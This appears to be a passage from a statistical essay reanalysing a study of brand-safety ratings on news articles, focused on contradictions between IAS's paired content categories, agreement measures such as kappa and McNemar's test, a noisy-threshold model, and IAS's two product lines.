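Smith and colleagues had ratings from more than one provider for 672 articles. They first compared overall verdicts, counting an article as unsafe if the provider flagged it for any reason. The providers disagreed on 23% of the 583 articles that two of them rated, and on 42% of the 89 articles, all from Forbes, that all three rated. Part of the disagreement reflects how many categories each provider has. IAS has 29 and flagged 54% of the articles it rated, while Oracle has ten and flagged 22%. But Oracle also flagged 21 articles that IAS rated safe, so it is not simply a more lenient version of IAS.

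The team then matched the providers' individual categories, leaving out pairs with ambiguous names. The providers disagreed in 231 of the 369 comparisons with at least one flag (63%). They disagreed in 27 of 31 comparisons for hate speech and in 35 of 63 for death, injury and military conflict. The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of about 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. For overall verdicts, alpha ranged from 0.19 between IAS and DoubleVerify to 0.53 between Oracle and DoubleVerify.

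Some of these disagreements come from plain errors. DoubleVerify did not flag the article on the Hezbollah pagers for death and injury, although the article reported 2,750 people injured. Oracle flagged a New Yorker article about "Black Identity" for crime. The team found the crime label troubling because earlier research has shown that content moderation errors disproportionately affect marginalized groups. However, it had too few relevant articles to test for such a bias.

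On these figures, IAS's "Adult" category agrees better with Oracle's "Adult" category than with IAS's own most closely related category, "Sexual Content". IAS's "Adult" labels conflicted with Oracle's on 14 of the 23 articles that either company flagged, and with its own "Sexual Content" labels on 155 of 179. The comparison with Oracle covers far fewer articles, from a different mix of sites, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For drugs, the two conflict rates were similar, with IAS conflicting with Oracle on eight of nine articles and with itself on 44 of 46.

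### Limits of the study

The main thing missing is human verdicts on the articles. The team proposes that experts label a set of articles to serve as a benchmark and is discussing the design with companies in the industry.

The sample includes only publishers that chose to put the ratings in their tags. Smith and colleagues assume that this choice is unrelated to the ratings, and plan to test the assumption. It could well be false, since a publisher that loses money to unsafe labels has more reason to look at the labels. This selection bias would distort the share of news that the providers flag. It is less clear why it would make two labels on the same article conflict, unless publishers also differ in which codes they load.

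All the articles are in English, and nearly all come from large, established news sites. The paper argues that its findings should extend to other languages, video and podcasts, because providers sell ratings for those too. This is plausible, but the study has no data on them. Even for news, the evidence on drugs is limited because it comes from 46 articles.

One of the six authors, Antonio Torres-Agüero, works for DeepSee.io, which analyzes websites for the advertising industry. The paper doesn't mention this when it discusses its limits. DeepSee.io is in a related business and might gain from doubts about IAS and DoubleVerify. The other five authors are at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and the US National Science Foundation supported the work. Any bias is more likely to have affected the choice of examples and the call for outside audits than the counts, which come from the providers'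 own ratings.

The published paper gives a GitHub address for the cleaned data. A recount could show the exact direction of the 155 conflicts and whether they cluster on a few sites, which might happen if some publishers' tags were incomplete.

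## Measures of contradiction

Smith and colleagues published only counts for IAS's paired categories. To turn the counts into a rate, an auditor has to choose what to divide by, and this choice can greatly change the result. IAS's two drug categories agree on about 97% of articles by one common measure and on 8% by another. The percentages and test results given here for the two pairs are new calculations from the published counts.

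Every measure starts from four numbers. For the drug pair they are:

| | "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" unsafe | "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Drugs" unsafe | $a = 2$ | $b = 33$ |
| "Drugs" safe | $c = 11$ | $d$ not reported |

For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", $a$ is 24 and $b + c$ is 155. The number of flags under "Adult" alone, $b$, is at least 147, and $c$ is at most 8.

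### Contradiction rate and positive agreement

The contradiction rate is the share of opposite labels among articles that the provider flagged under at least one of the two categories:

$$\text{contradiction rate} = \frac{b + c}{a + b + c}.$$

IAS flagged 179 articles in at least one of the categories "Adult" and "Sexual Content", and it labeled 155 of them (87%) safe in the other. For the two drug categories, the figure is 44 of 46 (96%). If a reader knows only that IAS flagged an article in at least one drug category, they should therefore expect it to be labeled safe in the other.

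Positive agreement counts flags instead of articles. It is the share of all flags that have a matching flag in the other category:

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}.$$

IAS put 48 drug flags on the 46 articles, and only four of them (two on each of two articles), or 8%, have a match. For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", 48 of 203 flags, or 24%, have a match. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, which they call the F-measure or F1, to compare a classifier's output with the correct answers.

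The two measures carry the same information, and one falls whenever the other rises, so an audit gains nothing by presenting them as separate findings. The contradiction rate is easier to explain, while positive agreement is easier to compare with other statistics. Neither uses $d$, so both can be calculated when nobody can count the safe items. *F-measure* (2025), a short statistical demonstration, gives the example of raters who mark parts of a text. Each rater may divide the text differently, so there is no fixed number of parts that both left unmarked.

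The contradiction rate can be high even when every label is right. Suppose a broad category correctly flags 100 articles and a narrow category inside it correctly flags 20 of them. The contradiction rate is then 80%. The rate measures error directly only if the two categories are supposed to mean the same thing.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of all articles on which the two labels match, including the $d$ articles labeled safe in both categories. At most 1,354 articles have IAS ratings in both formats, and 46 of those are flagged, so $d$ is at most $1{,}308$.

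The true total may be somewhat lower, because it's unclear whether the paper's count of articles with missing ratings includes those from The Globe and Mail. But the crawler took only about 100 articles from each site, so the total could hardly be below 1,250.

Raw agreement for the drug pair is 96.8% (1,310 of 1,354 articles), but nearly all of it comes from articles that have nothing to do with drugs. If IAS had never flagged anything under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", the only disagreements would be the 35 flags under "Drugs", and raw agreement would rise to 97.4%.

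Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if each category kept its number of flags but they fell on random articles:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. "Drugs" has 35 flags and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" has 13, so the chance agreement is

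$$p_e = \frac{35 \times 13 + 1319 \times 1341}{1354^2} \approx 0.965.$$

Random placement would give about 47.3 articles opposite labels, and IAS gave 44 articles opposite labels, so kappa is $1 - 44/47.3$, or 0.07. A real classifier with noisy scores would do better than random placement, because both scores would still depend on the text. For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", raw agreement is 89% and kappa is 0.20 or 0.21, depending on how the 155 conflicts divide.

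The total is inferred, so this table shows how much it matters. It keeps the 46 flagged drug articles fixed and varies the number of articles labeled safe in both categories.

| Articles with both ratings | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 4% | −0.56 | 8% |
| 500 | 91% | 0.05 | 8% |
| 1,254 | 96% | 0.07 | 8% |
| 1,354 | 97% | 0.07 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.08 | 8% |

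Adding safe articles, such as ones about gardening, can raise raw agreement almost to 100%. Kappa barely changes once the safe articles greatly outnumber the flagged ones, so an error of 100 in the total is harmless. As $d$ grows, kappa approaches positive agreement, as *F-measure* also shows. The negative value in the top row comes from leaving out the safe articles, a mistake an auditor could easily make with a file that contains only flagged pages.

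### Is the low kappa an artifact?

A provider could object that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no answer for 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but whose kappa was only 0.18. They had agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once. When the article rebalanced the agreements to 27 and 26, kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%.

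The kappa of 0.18 looks less paradoxical if we calculate agreement separately for each answer. With seven disagreements, the examiners' agreement was 104/111, or 94%, on "yes" and 2/9, or 22%, on "no". Kappa is close to the second figure because it mostly measures agreement on the rare label when labels are this unbalanced. Whether that is a defect depends on how much the rare label matters.

Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media posts to track harms from AI, had two annotators check the output of an automated pipeline, and they judged most of it correct. Kappa still fell to 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator had given the same answer every time. The study therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in such cases. Reporting AC1 was reasonable because "correct"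 was an informative answer.

The purpose of safety ratings is to identify rare unsafe content. AC1 for the drug pair is 0.97, which would suggest near-perfect consistency, yet the two categories share only two flags out of 48. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that AC1 comes very close to raw agreement when all the agreement is on a single answer, and here 1,308 of the 1,310 agreements are on "safe". An auditor who switched to AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox would therefore hide the inconsistency the audit was meant to find.

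The more common advice is to report raw agreement beside kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for language models that grade the safety of other models' answers. The paper's reason is that raw agreement helps separate inconsistent judging from the effects of unbalanced labels. It can't do this in the IAS data, where a useless category would also score 97%. A better suggestion, from the manual for the text-analysis toolkit GATE, is to add positive and negative agreement. Negative agreement is $2d/(2d + b + c)$, the counterpart of positive agreement for "safe" labels. The drug pair scores 98% on safe labels and 8% on flags, so the low kappa accurately describes the flags.

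Krippendorff's alpha, which Smith and colleagues used to compare providers, behaves much like kappa here. It allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make, between agreement across providers and agreement within IAS. Alpha was 0.54 between IAS's and Oracle's "Adult" categories and 0.19 between their "Drugs" categories. Within IAS, it comes to 0.17 for "Adult" and "Sexual Content" and 0.07 for the drug pair. The comparisons with Oracle cover different and far fewer articles, so the drug figures are too close to rank. The gap for "Adult" is large and consistent with the conflict rates.

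### Conditional and overall violation rates

All the measures so far treat the two categories alike. If one category lies inside the other, only one direction of conflict breaks the rule, and the right denominator is the number of articles to which the rule applies. For a rule that everything flagged under A must also be flagged under B, the two rates are

$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{b}{a + b}, \qquad \text{overall rate} = \frac{b}{a + b + c + d}.$$

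Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, defined both rates for any if-then rule. They tested models that classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric, so a model that labels sentence P as contradicting sentence H should also label H as contradicting P. BERT, a widely used language model, broke this rule on 18.6% of 100,000 sentence pairs. The rule applies only when the model labels at least one direction a contradiction, and among those pairs BERT broke it 60.3% of the time. For a rule connecting three sentences, the overall rate was 4.7% and the conditional rate was 14.9%.

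They recommend using both because a model can lower its overall rate by rarely triggering the rule. This seems to have happened in their results for BERT with 5% of the training data. A second round of training reduced the overall rate of symmetry violations from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised the conditional rate from 62.4% to 67.1%. Dividing the overall rate by the conditional rate shows that the rule applied to about 41% of pairs before and 33% after, so the model found fewer contradictions and was less consistent about the ones it found.

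A safety classifier could likewise improve its score just by flagging less, without becoming more consistent. The table gives both rates for the IAS pairs under each possible containment, again assuming 1,354 articles.

| Rule | Articles it applies to | Violations | Conditional rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adult" lies inside "Sexual Content" | 171–179 | 147–155 | 86–87% | 11% |
| "Sexual Content" lies inside "Adult" | 24–32 | 0–8 | 0–25% | 0–0.6% |
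| "Drugs" lies inside "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" | 35 | 33 | 94% | 2.4% |
| "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" lies inside "Drugs" | 13 | 11 | 85% | 0.8% |

The bottom row shows why the denominator matters. IAS broke the rule on 11 articles, which is 0.8% of all 1,354 but 85% of the 13 to which the rule applies.

For drugs, the labels break the rule nearly every time it applies, whichever category is taken to contain the other. For the other pair, the result depends on which category is taken to be broader. IAS's published wording makes "Sexual Content" the broader category, and the labels fit that reading badly. They fit the opposite reading, with "Adult" as the broader category, fairly well, since at least three quarters of the articles flagged under "Sexual Content" also have an "Adult" flag.

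If the categories mean the same thing, a flag under either one triggers the rule, and opposite labels break it. Li and colleagues' conditional rate then equals the contradiction rate.

Publishers and advertisers can use the overall rate to see how many pages are affected. On the published wording, violations between "Adult" and "Sexual Content" affect about one article in nine, and violations between the drug categories affect about one in 41. The drug labels are still at least as inconsistent when they apply.

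### Lopsided disagreement

McNemar's test shows whether an imbalance like the 33 to 11 split in the drug conflicts could easily be luck. If both categories flagged articles at the same underlying rate, each conflict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test asks for nothing but the two counts, so the uncertain total drops out:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(33 - 11)^2}{44} = 11.$$

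Under the coin-toss assumption, the probability of an imbalance at least this large is about 0.0009, using a large-sample approximation. The exact value is 0.0013, which is twice the probability of getting 11 or fewer heads in 44 tosses.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called the mid-p test. It subtracts the probability of the observed result (here, exactly 11 heads) from the two-sided exact figure, giving 0.0008. They compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference between the two rates. The usual exact test was too cautious, with a false alarm rate rarely much above 3% instead of near 5%. The mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real differences almost as well as the approximation. The choice can matter in small samples. In one of their examples, a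 study of 21 children, the exact test gave 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039, which fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 cut-off. For the IAS drug labels, every version leads to the same conclusion. No test is needed for "Adult" and "Sexual Content", with at least 147 conflicts against at most 8.

McNemar's test detects whether two categories flag content at different rates, but categories can flag at the same rate and still be inconsistent. If the 44 drug conflicts had split 22 and 22, the test would have found no difference, and the contradiction rate would still be 96%. Even if two categories never agreed, an audit that reported only this test could miss the inconsistency.

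Some of the disagreement in these counts is unavoidable because one category has more flags than the other. "Drugs" has 35 flags and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" has 13, so even if every flag in the smaller set had a match, 22 articles would have opposite labels. The other 22 conflicts arise because the flags fell on different articles. For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", the difference in numbers makes at least 139 of the 155 conflicts unavoidable. The main thing to explain for that pair is therefore why "Adult" flags so many more articles, whereas for the drug pair it is also necessary to explain why the two categories flag different ones.

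### Risk levels

A yes-or-no measure counts a conflict between "safe" and "low" the same as one between "safe" and "high". Numbering the levels from 0 for safe to 3 for high makes it possible to measure the distance between the two ratings. Among the drug articles with opposite labels, 30 have ratings one step apart, 13 two steps and one three steps. Two more articles have both flags but at different levels, so their ratings are one or two steps apart. The average gap over the 46 articles is therefore between 1.3 and 1.4 steps. For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", the same calculation gives 1.1 to 1.2 steps over 179 articles.

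Weighted kappa combines these distances with the correction for chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total observed distance to the total distance expected from random placement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it over ordinary kappa whenever ratings have an order. For the drug pair it is between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the unpublished levels of the two articles with both flags. Even when risk levels are taken into account, the drug ratings are therefore about as far apart as chance would put them.

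But the steps may not be equally important. An advertiser who avoids every flagged page is affected by a disagreement between "safe" and "low", which is one step, but not by one between "low" and "high", which is two. The reverse is true for an advertiser who accepts low risk. Squaring the distances, a common alternative, gives large gaps more weight but doesn't solve this problem. A simpler approach is to repeat the two-by-two table with a stricter cut-off, counting only medium and high ratings as flags. The published counts don't allow this for articles with both flags, but they do show that 36 of the 155 sexual-content conflicts (23%) and 14 of the 44 drug conflicts (32%) would remain under the stricter cut-off.

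### Confidence intervals

Forty-six articles are a small sample, and another crawl would have found different ones. The textbook 95% confidence interval for the drug pair's contradiction rate runs from 90% to 102%, which is impossible. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, warns against this method for samples smaller than a few hundred. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. For a rate $p$ observed on $n$ articles, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

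$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Measure | Counts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate, "Adult" and "Sexual Content" | 155/179 | 87% | 81–91% |
| Contradiction rate, drug pair | 44/46 | 96% | 85–99% |
| Conditional rate, "Drugs" the narrower category | 33/35 | 94% | 81–98% |
| Conditional rate, "Drugs" the broader category | 11/13 | 85% | 58–96% |

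The contradiction rates are high even at the lower ends of their intervals, but the intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that the drug labels are more contradictory. The last row is much less precise. Its 11 violations in 13 articles (85%) are compatible with a true rate only a little above one half, which would still be bad but not a near-total failure.

Positive agreement is not a simple average, and *Position* points out that the standard method doesn't apply to F-scores. However, positive agreement depends only on the contradiction rate $r$ and equals $2(1 - r)/(2 - r)$, so we can convert the limits for $r$ directly. This gives 17–32% for "Adult" and "Sexual Content" and 2–25% for the drug pair.

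All these intervals, and McNemar's test, assume that the articles are independent, which is probably false. Articles from one site share subjects, style and tag settings, and if a site's tags dropped a code, all of that site's conflicts would have the same cause. If such clustering halved the effective size of the drug sample, the interval for its contradiction rate would widen to about 79–99%. The intervals also don't account for possible mistakes in the key that translates IAS's numeric codes, which would bias the rates.

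### What an audit should report

The most useful thing an audit can publish is the full table of counts for each pair of categories, including the articles labeled safe in both. Anyone can then calculate whichever measure they prefer. With risk levels, each table is four-by-four.

If the published definitions put one category inside the other, an audit should report the conditional violation rate as the main figure, with its interval and the number of articles to which the rule applies. It should also report the overall rate, to show how much content is affected and to reveal whether a provider has reduced violations only by flagging less. Where the definitions are unclear, as they are for IAS's drug categories, the audit should give the conditional rate in both directions. For categories that are meant to be equivalent, the contradiction rate is the better main figure.

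Kappa is worth adding for comparison with other studies, provided positive agreement appears next to it. Raw agreement should never appear alone. McNemar's test can show that one category is flagged more often than the other, but it doesn't measure contradiction.

These figures should also be kept separate for each pair of categories. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends kappa to items that can belong to several categories at once, advises checking each category's contribution because a combined score can hide poor agreement in one category. IAS's 29 categories form 406 pairs, most of them unrelated, so an average over all pairs would hide both conflicts described here.

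## How much contradiction noise and thresholds produce

IAS gave opposite labels to 87% of the articles it flagged as "Adult" or "Sexual Content", and to 96% of those it flagged under either drug category. Zero is the wrong baseline for judging these high rates, because every classifier's scores contain some error, and a small error can move an article across a threshold. Even two good classifiers that measure the same thing will contradict each other on a surprisingly large share of the articles they flag.

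### Two noisy scores

Suppose every article has two scores, $X$ and $Y$, one for each category. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation $r$ is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The classifier flags the 5% of articles with the highest scores in each category, so both thresholds are $t = 1.645$.

One way to get such scores is to measure the same quality twice, with independent random errors. In that case $r$ is the share of the variation in each score that comes from the articles themselves, so at $r = 0.8$ noise makes up the remaining fifth.

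The share of one category's flags that have a match in the other is

$$c = \frac{P(X \ge t,\; Y \ge t)}{P(X \ge t)}.$$

If each category flags 100 articles, $100c$ articles have both flags and $100(1-c)$ have only the first, with the same number having only the second. The contradiction rate is therefore $2(1-c)/(2-c)$. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Correlation $r$ | Flags with a match | Contradiction rate |
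|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 88% | 21% |

At a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call strong, two thirds of the flagged articles have opposite labels. At 0.95, two fifths still do.

The middle column matches a table in Taylor and Russell's *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939) to the nearest percentage point, except that the table gives 73% instead of 74% for a correlation of 0.95. The table shows what share of the job applicants selected by a test would be satisfactory employees. The mathematics is the same, with "selected" and "satisfactory" in place of the two flags.

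### Why rare flags seldom coincide

When scores follow a bell curve, most articles above a high threshold are only just above it. If the threshold flags 5% of articles, about two thirds of those flagged score within half a standard deviation of it, where a modest error can change the label.

The second score also tends to be less extreme than the first. The average flagged article scores 2.06. At $r = 0.8$, its expected score in the other category is $0.8 \times 2.06 = 1.65$, almost exactly the threshold. About half of the flagged articles therefore do not get the second flag. An article exactly at the first threshold has only a 29% chance of getting the second flag.

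The contradiction rate rises as flags become rarer. With $r$ still at 0.8, it is 34% when each category flags half of all articles, 52% at a fifth, 61% at a tenth, 67% at a twentieth and 77% at a hundredth. *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (2009) recounts Sibuya's theorem that, for normal scores with any correlation below 1, the share of matching flags falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

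Real scores may contradict each other less often than the normal model predicts. *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012), a paper on financial crises, rejects that model for joint losses because it makes extreme losses look independent. The same objection probably applies here, since an openly pornographic text should score very high under both "Adult" and "Sexual Content". If so, the model predicts too many contradictions about extreme content, which favours the provider.

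### When one category is stricter

One threshold can be stricter than the other. In the next table, category A always flags 5% of articles, category B flags a growing share, and the correlation stays at 0.8. The counts are per 10,000 articles.

| B flags | Both | Only A | Only B | Contradiction rate | Rate if $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 248 | 252 | 252 | 67% | 0% |
| 10% | 353 | 147 | 647 | 69% | 50% |
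| 20% | 445 | 55 | 1,555 | 78% | 75% |

Lowering B's threshold means B matches more of A's flags, but it also creates many flags under B alone, so the disagreement becomes one-sided. When B flags 20% of articles, 97% of the conflicts are articles that only B flags. With no noise (last column), the contradiction rate is still 75%, because B flags four times as many articles as A.

A lopsided split is therefore consistent with either unequal strictness or a broader category. A lower threshold for "sexual content" and a wider definition of it can both add flags on the same articles, and the model cannot separate the two effects.

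### Fitting the model to the IAS labels

The model can also be used to estimate $r$ from the number of articles flagged under each category and under both. One can set the two thresholds to match the counts for each category, then find the value of $r$ that reproduces the count for both. This value is called the tetrachoric correlation. The statistician Karl Pearson proposed it in 1900 (Ekström, 2011, *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*).

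If 1,354 articles have both ratings, the correlation for the drug pair is about 0.37. This estimate is very rough because it depends on two articles with both flags. With the number of flags in each category held fixed, the 95% interval for the contradiction rate corresponds to correlations from about 0.1 to 0.7.

For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", the estimated correlation depends on how many articles IAS flagged under "Sexual Content" alone. It is about 0.70 if there were eight, the most the published charts allow, and 0.77 if there were four. If there were none, even a perfect correlation would fit the charts.

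Using the real thresholds makes a big difference to the implied correlations. If each category had flagged 5% of articles, the observed contradiction rates would have implied only 0.49 for the sexual-content pair and 0.13 for the drug pair.

The next table shows the contradiction rate that each correlation would produce with IAS's actual numbers of flags. The calculation for the first pair uses an assumed count of eight flags under "Sexual Content" alone.

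| Correlation | "Adult" and "Sexual Content" | Drug pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% |
| 1 | 81% | 63% |
| Observed | 87% | 96% |

For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", two strongly correlated scores would produce nearly as many contradictions as IAS did, because "Adult" has at least five times as many flags. But noise doesn't explain why "Sexual Content", supposedly the broader category, has so many fewer flags. Either the thresholds are far apart or the categories don't cover what their descriptions imply.

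The drug labels are harder to explain by noise and thresholds. With a correlation of 0.8, about eight of the 13 articles flagged under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" should also have a "Drugs" flag, but only two do. If the articles are independent, the chance of two or fewer matches is about one in a thousand.

If both scores measured the same thing, noise could still produce a correlation of 0.37, but errors would have to make up 63% of the variation in each score. It seems more likely that the scores measure partly different things, or that some of the "safe" labels are defaults or missing codes. The two categories may also have separate engines.

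### What a good fit does not prove

The model fits both pairs perfectly, but this is not evidence for the model, because it would fit any two-by-two table, including one that noisy scores did not produce. Three numbers determine the proportions in such a table, and the model has three adjustable parameters (two thresholds and a correlation).

Pearson's former student George Udny Yule objected to assuming hidden scores. Pearson had applied the method to smallpox patients, and Yule replied that those who died "are all equally dead". The objection is weaker for a classifier, which typically does compute a score. But hand-written rules can override the score, and the scores may not be normally distributed. *Correlation Coefficients*, a page on statistical methods, quotes Nunnally's 1967 warning that such estimates can be off by more than 0.20 when the scores aren't normal. An error of that size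 could move the drug pair from 0.37 to 0.57, though not to 0.8.

Risk levels would allow a real test of the model. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* describes the version for ordered grades, which assumes that several thresholds divide one hidden score into grades. With four levels per category, a table has 16 cells and therefore 15 free numbers. The model has only seven parameters (three thresholds for each category and one correlation), so it could fail to fit. Smith and colleagues did not publish the full four-by-four tables, so only a cruder check is possible.

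### Do the risk levels suggest borderline scores?

If noise pushed an article just over one threshold and left it just under the other, the flag should be for "low" risk. A conflict between "safe" and "medium" or "high" requires a bigger gap between the scores. This assumes that the levels are cut-offs on the same score, which IAS has not confirmed.

In 77% of the conflicts between "Adult" and "Sexual Content", the flag is low risk, as borderline scores would predict. In the other 36, it is medium or high risk, but unequal thresholds can account for many of these. "Sexual Content" flags so few articles that one with a fairly high "Adult" score may still be labeled "safe" for "Sexual Content". If 40 "Adult" flags were medium or high risk, for example, the fitted correlation of 0.70 would leave about 28 of them without a matching "Sexual Content" flag. The actual number is between 28 and 36.

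It would help to know whether matched flags have higher risk levels than unmatched ones, but the published counts don't show this. Twelve of the 24 articles with both flags have two different levels, so at least 12 of their 48 flags (25%) are above low risk. That minimum is close to the 23% among the conflicts, but the true share could be much higher.

Among the drug conflicts, the flags under "Drugs" alone are nearly all low risk, which fits borderline scores well. The flags under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" alone are all medium risk, which borderline scores don't explain well unless the publishers' tags don't record low risk for that category.

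IAS rated the Samsung article high risk under "Drugs" for no apparent reason. The article is clearly not a borderline case, so a small random error around a threshold would not produce this rating. Either something in the article badly misled the classifier, or the rating belonged to a different version of the page.

### Human labels as a source of noise

Classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled, and people disagree too. In an early study, *Sex, drugs, and violence*, Raimondo and Rudzicz (2016) had three online workers rate each of more than 1,000 story excerpts from the self-publishing site Wattpad on a four-point scale from harmless to explicit. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was 0.17 for violence, 0.13 for sexual content and 0.01 for substance abuse, which is indistinguishable from chance. Drug ratings were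 also the rarest.

Agreement between annotators has been much higher in more recent projects, at least on sexual material. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three trained native speakers label each tweet. They planted test items in every batch and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed one. Kappa for adult content averaged 0.71 across eight languages, ranging from 0.56 in English to 0.92 in Turkish.

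These figures give a human baseline for contradiction rates. Because adult content is rare in the tweets, kappa is close to positive agreement. At a kappa of 0.56, two people contradict each other on about 61% of the tweets that either of them flags, even though both apply the same definition to the same text. At the average kappa of 0.71, they contradict each other on 45%. IAS's rate of 87% is higher than both, but its two categories differ far more in how often they flag content than two careful annotators normally would.

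Agreement depends heavily on which items people are asked to judge. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), kappa was 0.88 for safe against unsafe and 0.89 for adult content, but the adult category contained only unsafe examples, which removes most of the hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) instead selected difficult prompts, those to which a classifier had given a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Kappa was 0.55, and the new labels matched the original dataset's labels on only 72% of prompts. Agreement can be lower still for harms that are harder to define. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, kappa for harmful against safe answers averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

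When people disagree, they usually choose neighboring grades. Ferrao and colleagues found this on a four-point scale of harm, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found it in ratings of AI models' answers. Human raters therefore also produce conflicts between "safe" and "low", but rarely between "safe" and "high".

Closely related categories are especially hard to label consistently. In *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to separate hate speech from other hostile language, but merged the two categories because the annotators agreed so little. A provider that keeps such categories separate has to train its classifiers on labels that people cannot assign consistently.

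Annotators' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, though less so for a rare subject such as drugs, but systematic differences between annotators don't. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm. They disagreed most in the middle and upper part of the scale. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. The raters' traits, including combinations of traits, explained about 7% of the variation in the ratings. If a provider used different groups of annotators for two related categories, the classifier could learn a stricter standard for one category than for the other, and more training data from the same groups would not remove the gap.

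## What the pattern suggests about how the system is built

The two labels in each IAS pair may not come from the same classifier. Publishers receive "Adult" and "Drugs" as plain words and "Sexual Content" and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" as numeric codes, and IAS sells the two groups as different products. If different software produces the two groups, the contradictions are disagreements between classifiers.

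Smith and colleagues counted conflicts for two pairs of IAS categories, each with one category from the older product and one from the newer. Without a pair from within one product for comparison, the counts can't distinguish a split between products from ordinary inconsistency. Documents about the company's products are more informative.

### Two product lines

In 2017, Integral Ad Science rated pages under eight core categories: adult, alcohol, gambling, hate speech, illegal downloads, illegal drugs, offensive language and violence. Its annual report for 2021 lists the same eight as "standard categories". Seven of them match the seven keys in the study's data. The eighth, gambling, is probably missing because Google offers that category to advertisers only for mobile apps.

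The numbered segments belong to a newer product called Context Control. Much of its technology came from ADmantX, a company that classified web pages by meaning. IAS bought ADmantX in November 2019, according to PPC Land. When it announced the purchase, IAS named the FT and Sky among ADmantX's clients. ADmantX already sold its own brand safety ratings, so at the end of 2019 IAS owned two working systems built by different companies. In the press release for the new product, *IAS introduces 'Context Control'* (2020), IAS says the product "now incorporates" the semantic technology. IAS gives the example of telling a gun shot from a basketball shot, which a keyword filter can't do.

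The fullest account of the scoring for the standard categories is from 2017. IAS weighed several sources of evidence, including a page's text, files, metadata and links, and compared the result with thresholds. Quantcast's glossary describes nearly every segment "as rated by the IAS semantic intelligence engine". In MediaPost's *IAS Advances Contextual Targeting With Launch Of Control Panel For Planning, Reporting*, the company's product chief, Tom Sharma, says IAS makes the segments by passing pages through "our contextual engine", which looks for emotion and perspective as well as content. According to the 2021 annual report, this technology uses a knowledge graph, a database of how people, things and ideas are connected.

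Advertisers also select the two groups separately. In the file format for Google's buying software, a standard category has a name, such as "ADULT_HR" for high-risk adult content, while a segment has a seven-digit number. Quantcast's software has a list of standard categories to tick and, below it, a box for segment numbers, which Quantcast describes as going "beyond the standard brand safety offering".

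The category lists overlap in a way that also points to separate origins. Six of the seven standard categories have a close counterpart among the segments:

| Standard category | Closest segment |
|---|---|
| "Adult" | "Sexual Content" |
| "Drugs" | "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" |
| "Alcohol" | "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" |
| "Hate speech" | "Incitement of Hatred" |
| "Offensive Language" | "Obscenities" |
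| "Illegal Downloadable Material" | "Online Piracy" |
| "Violence" | no single counterpart |

A team designing one list from scratch would have little reason to include both illegal downloads and online piracy. This duplication would result if a company added a second list while keeping its customers' old settings working.

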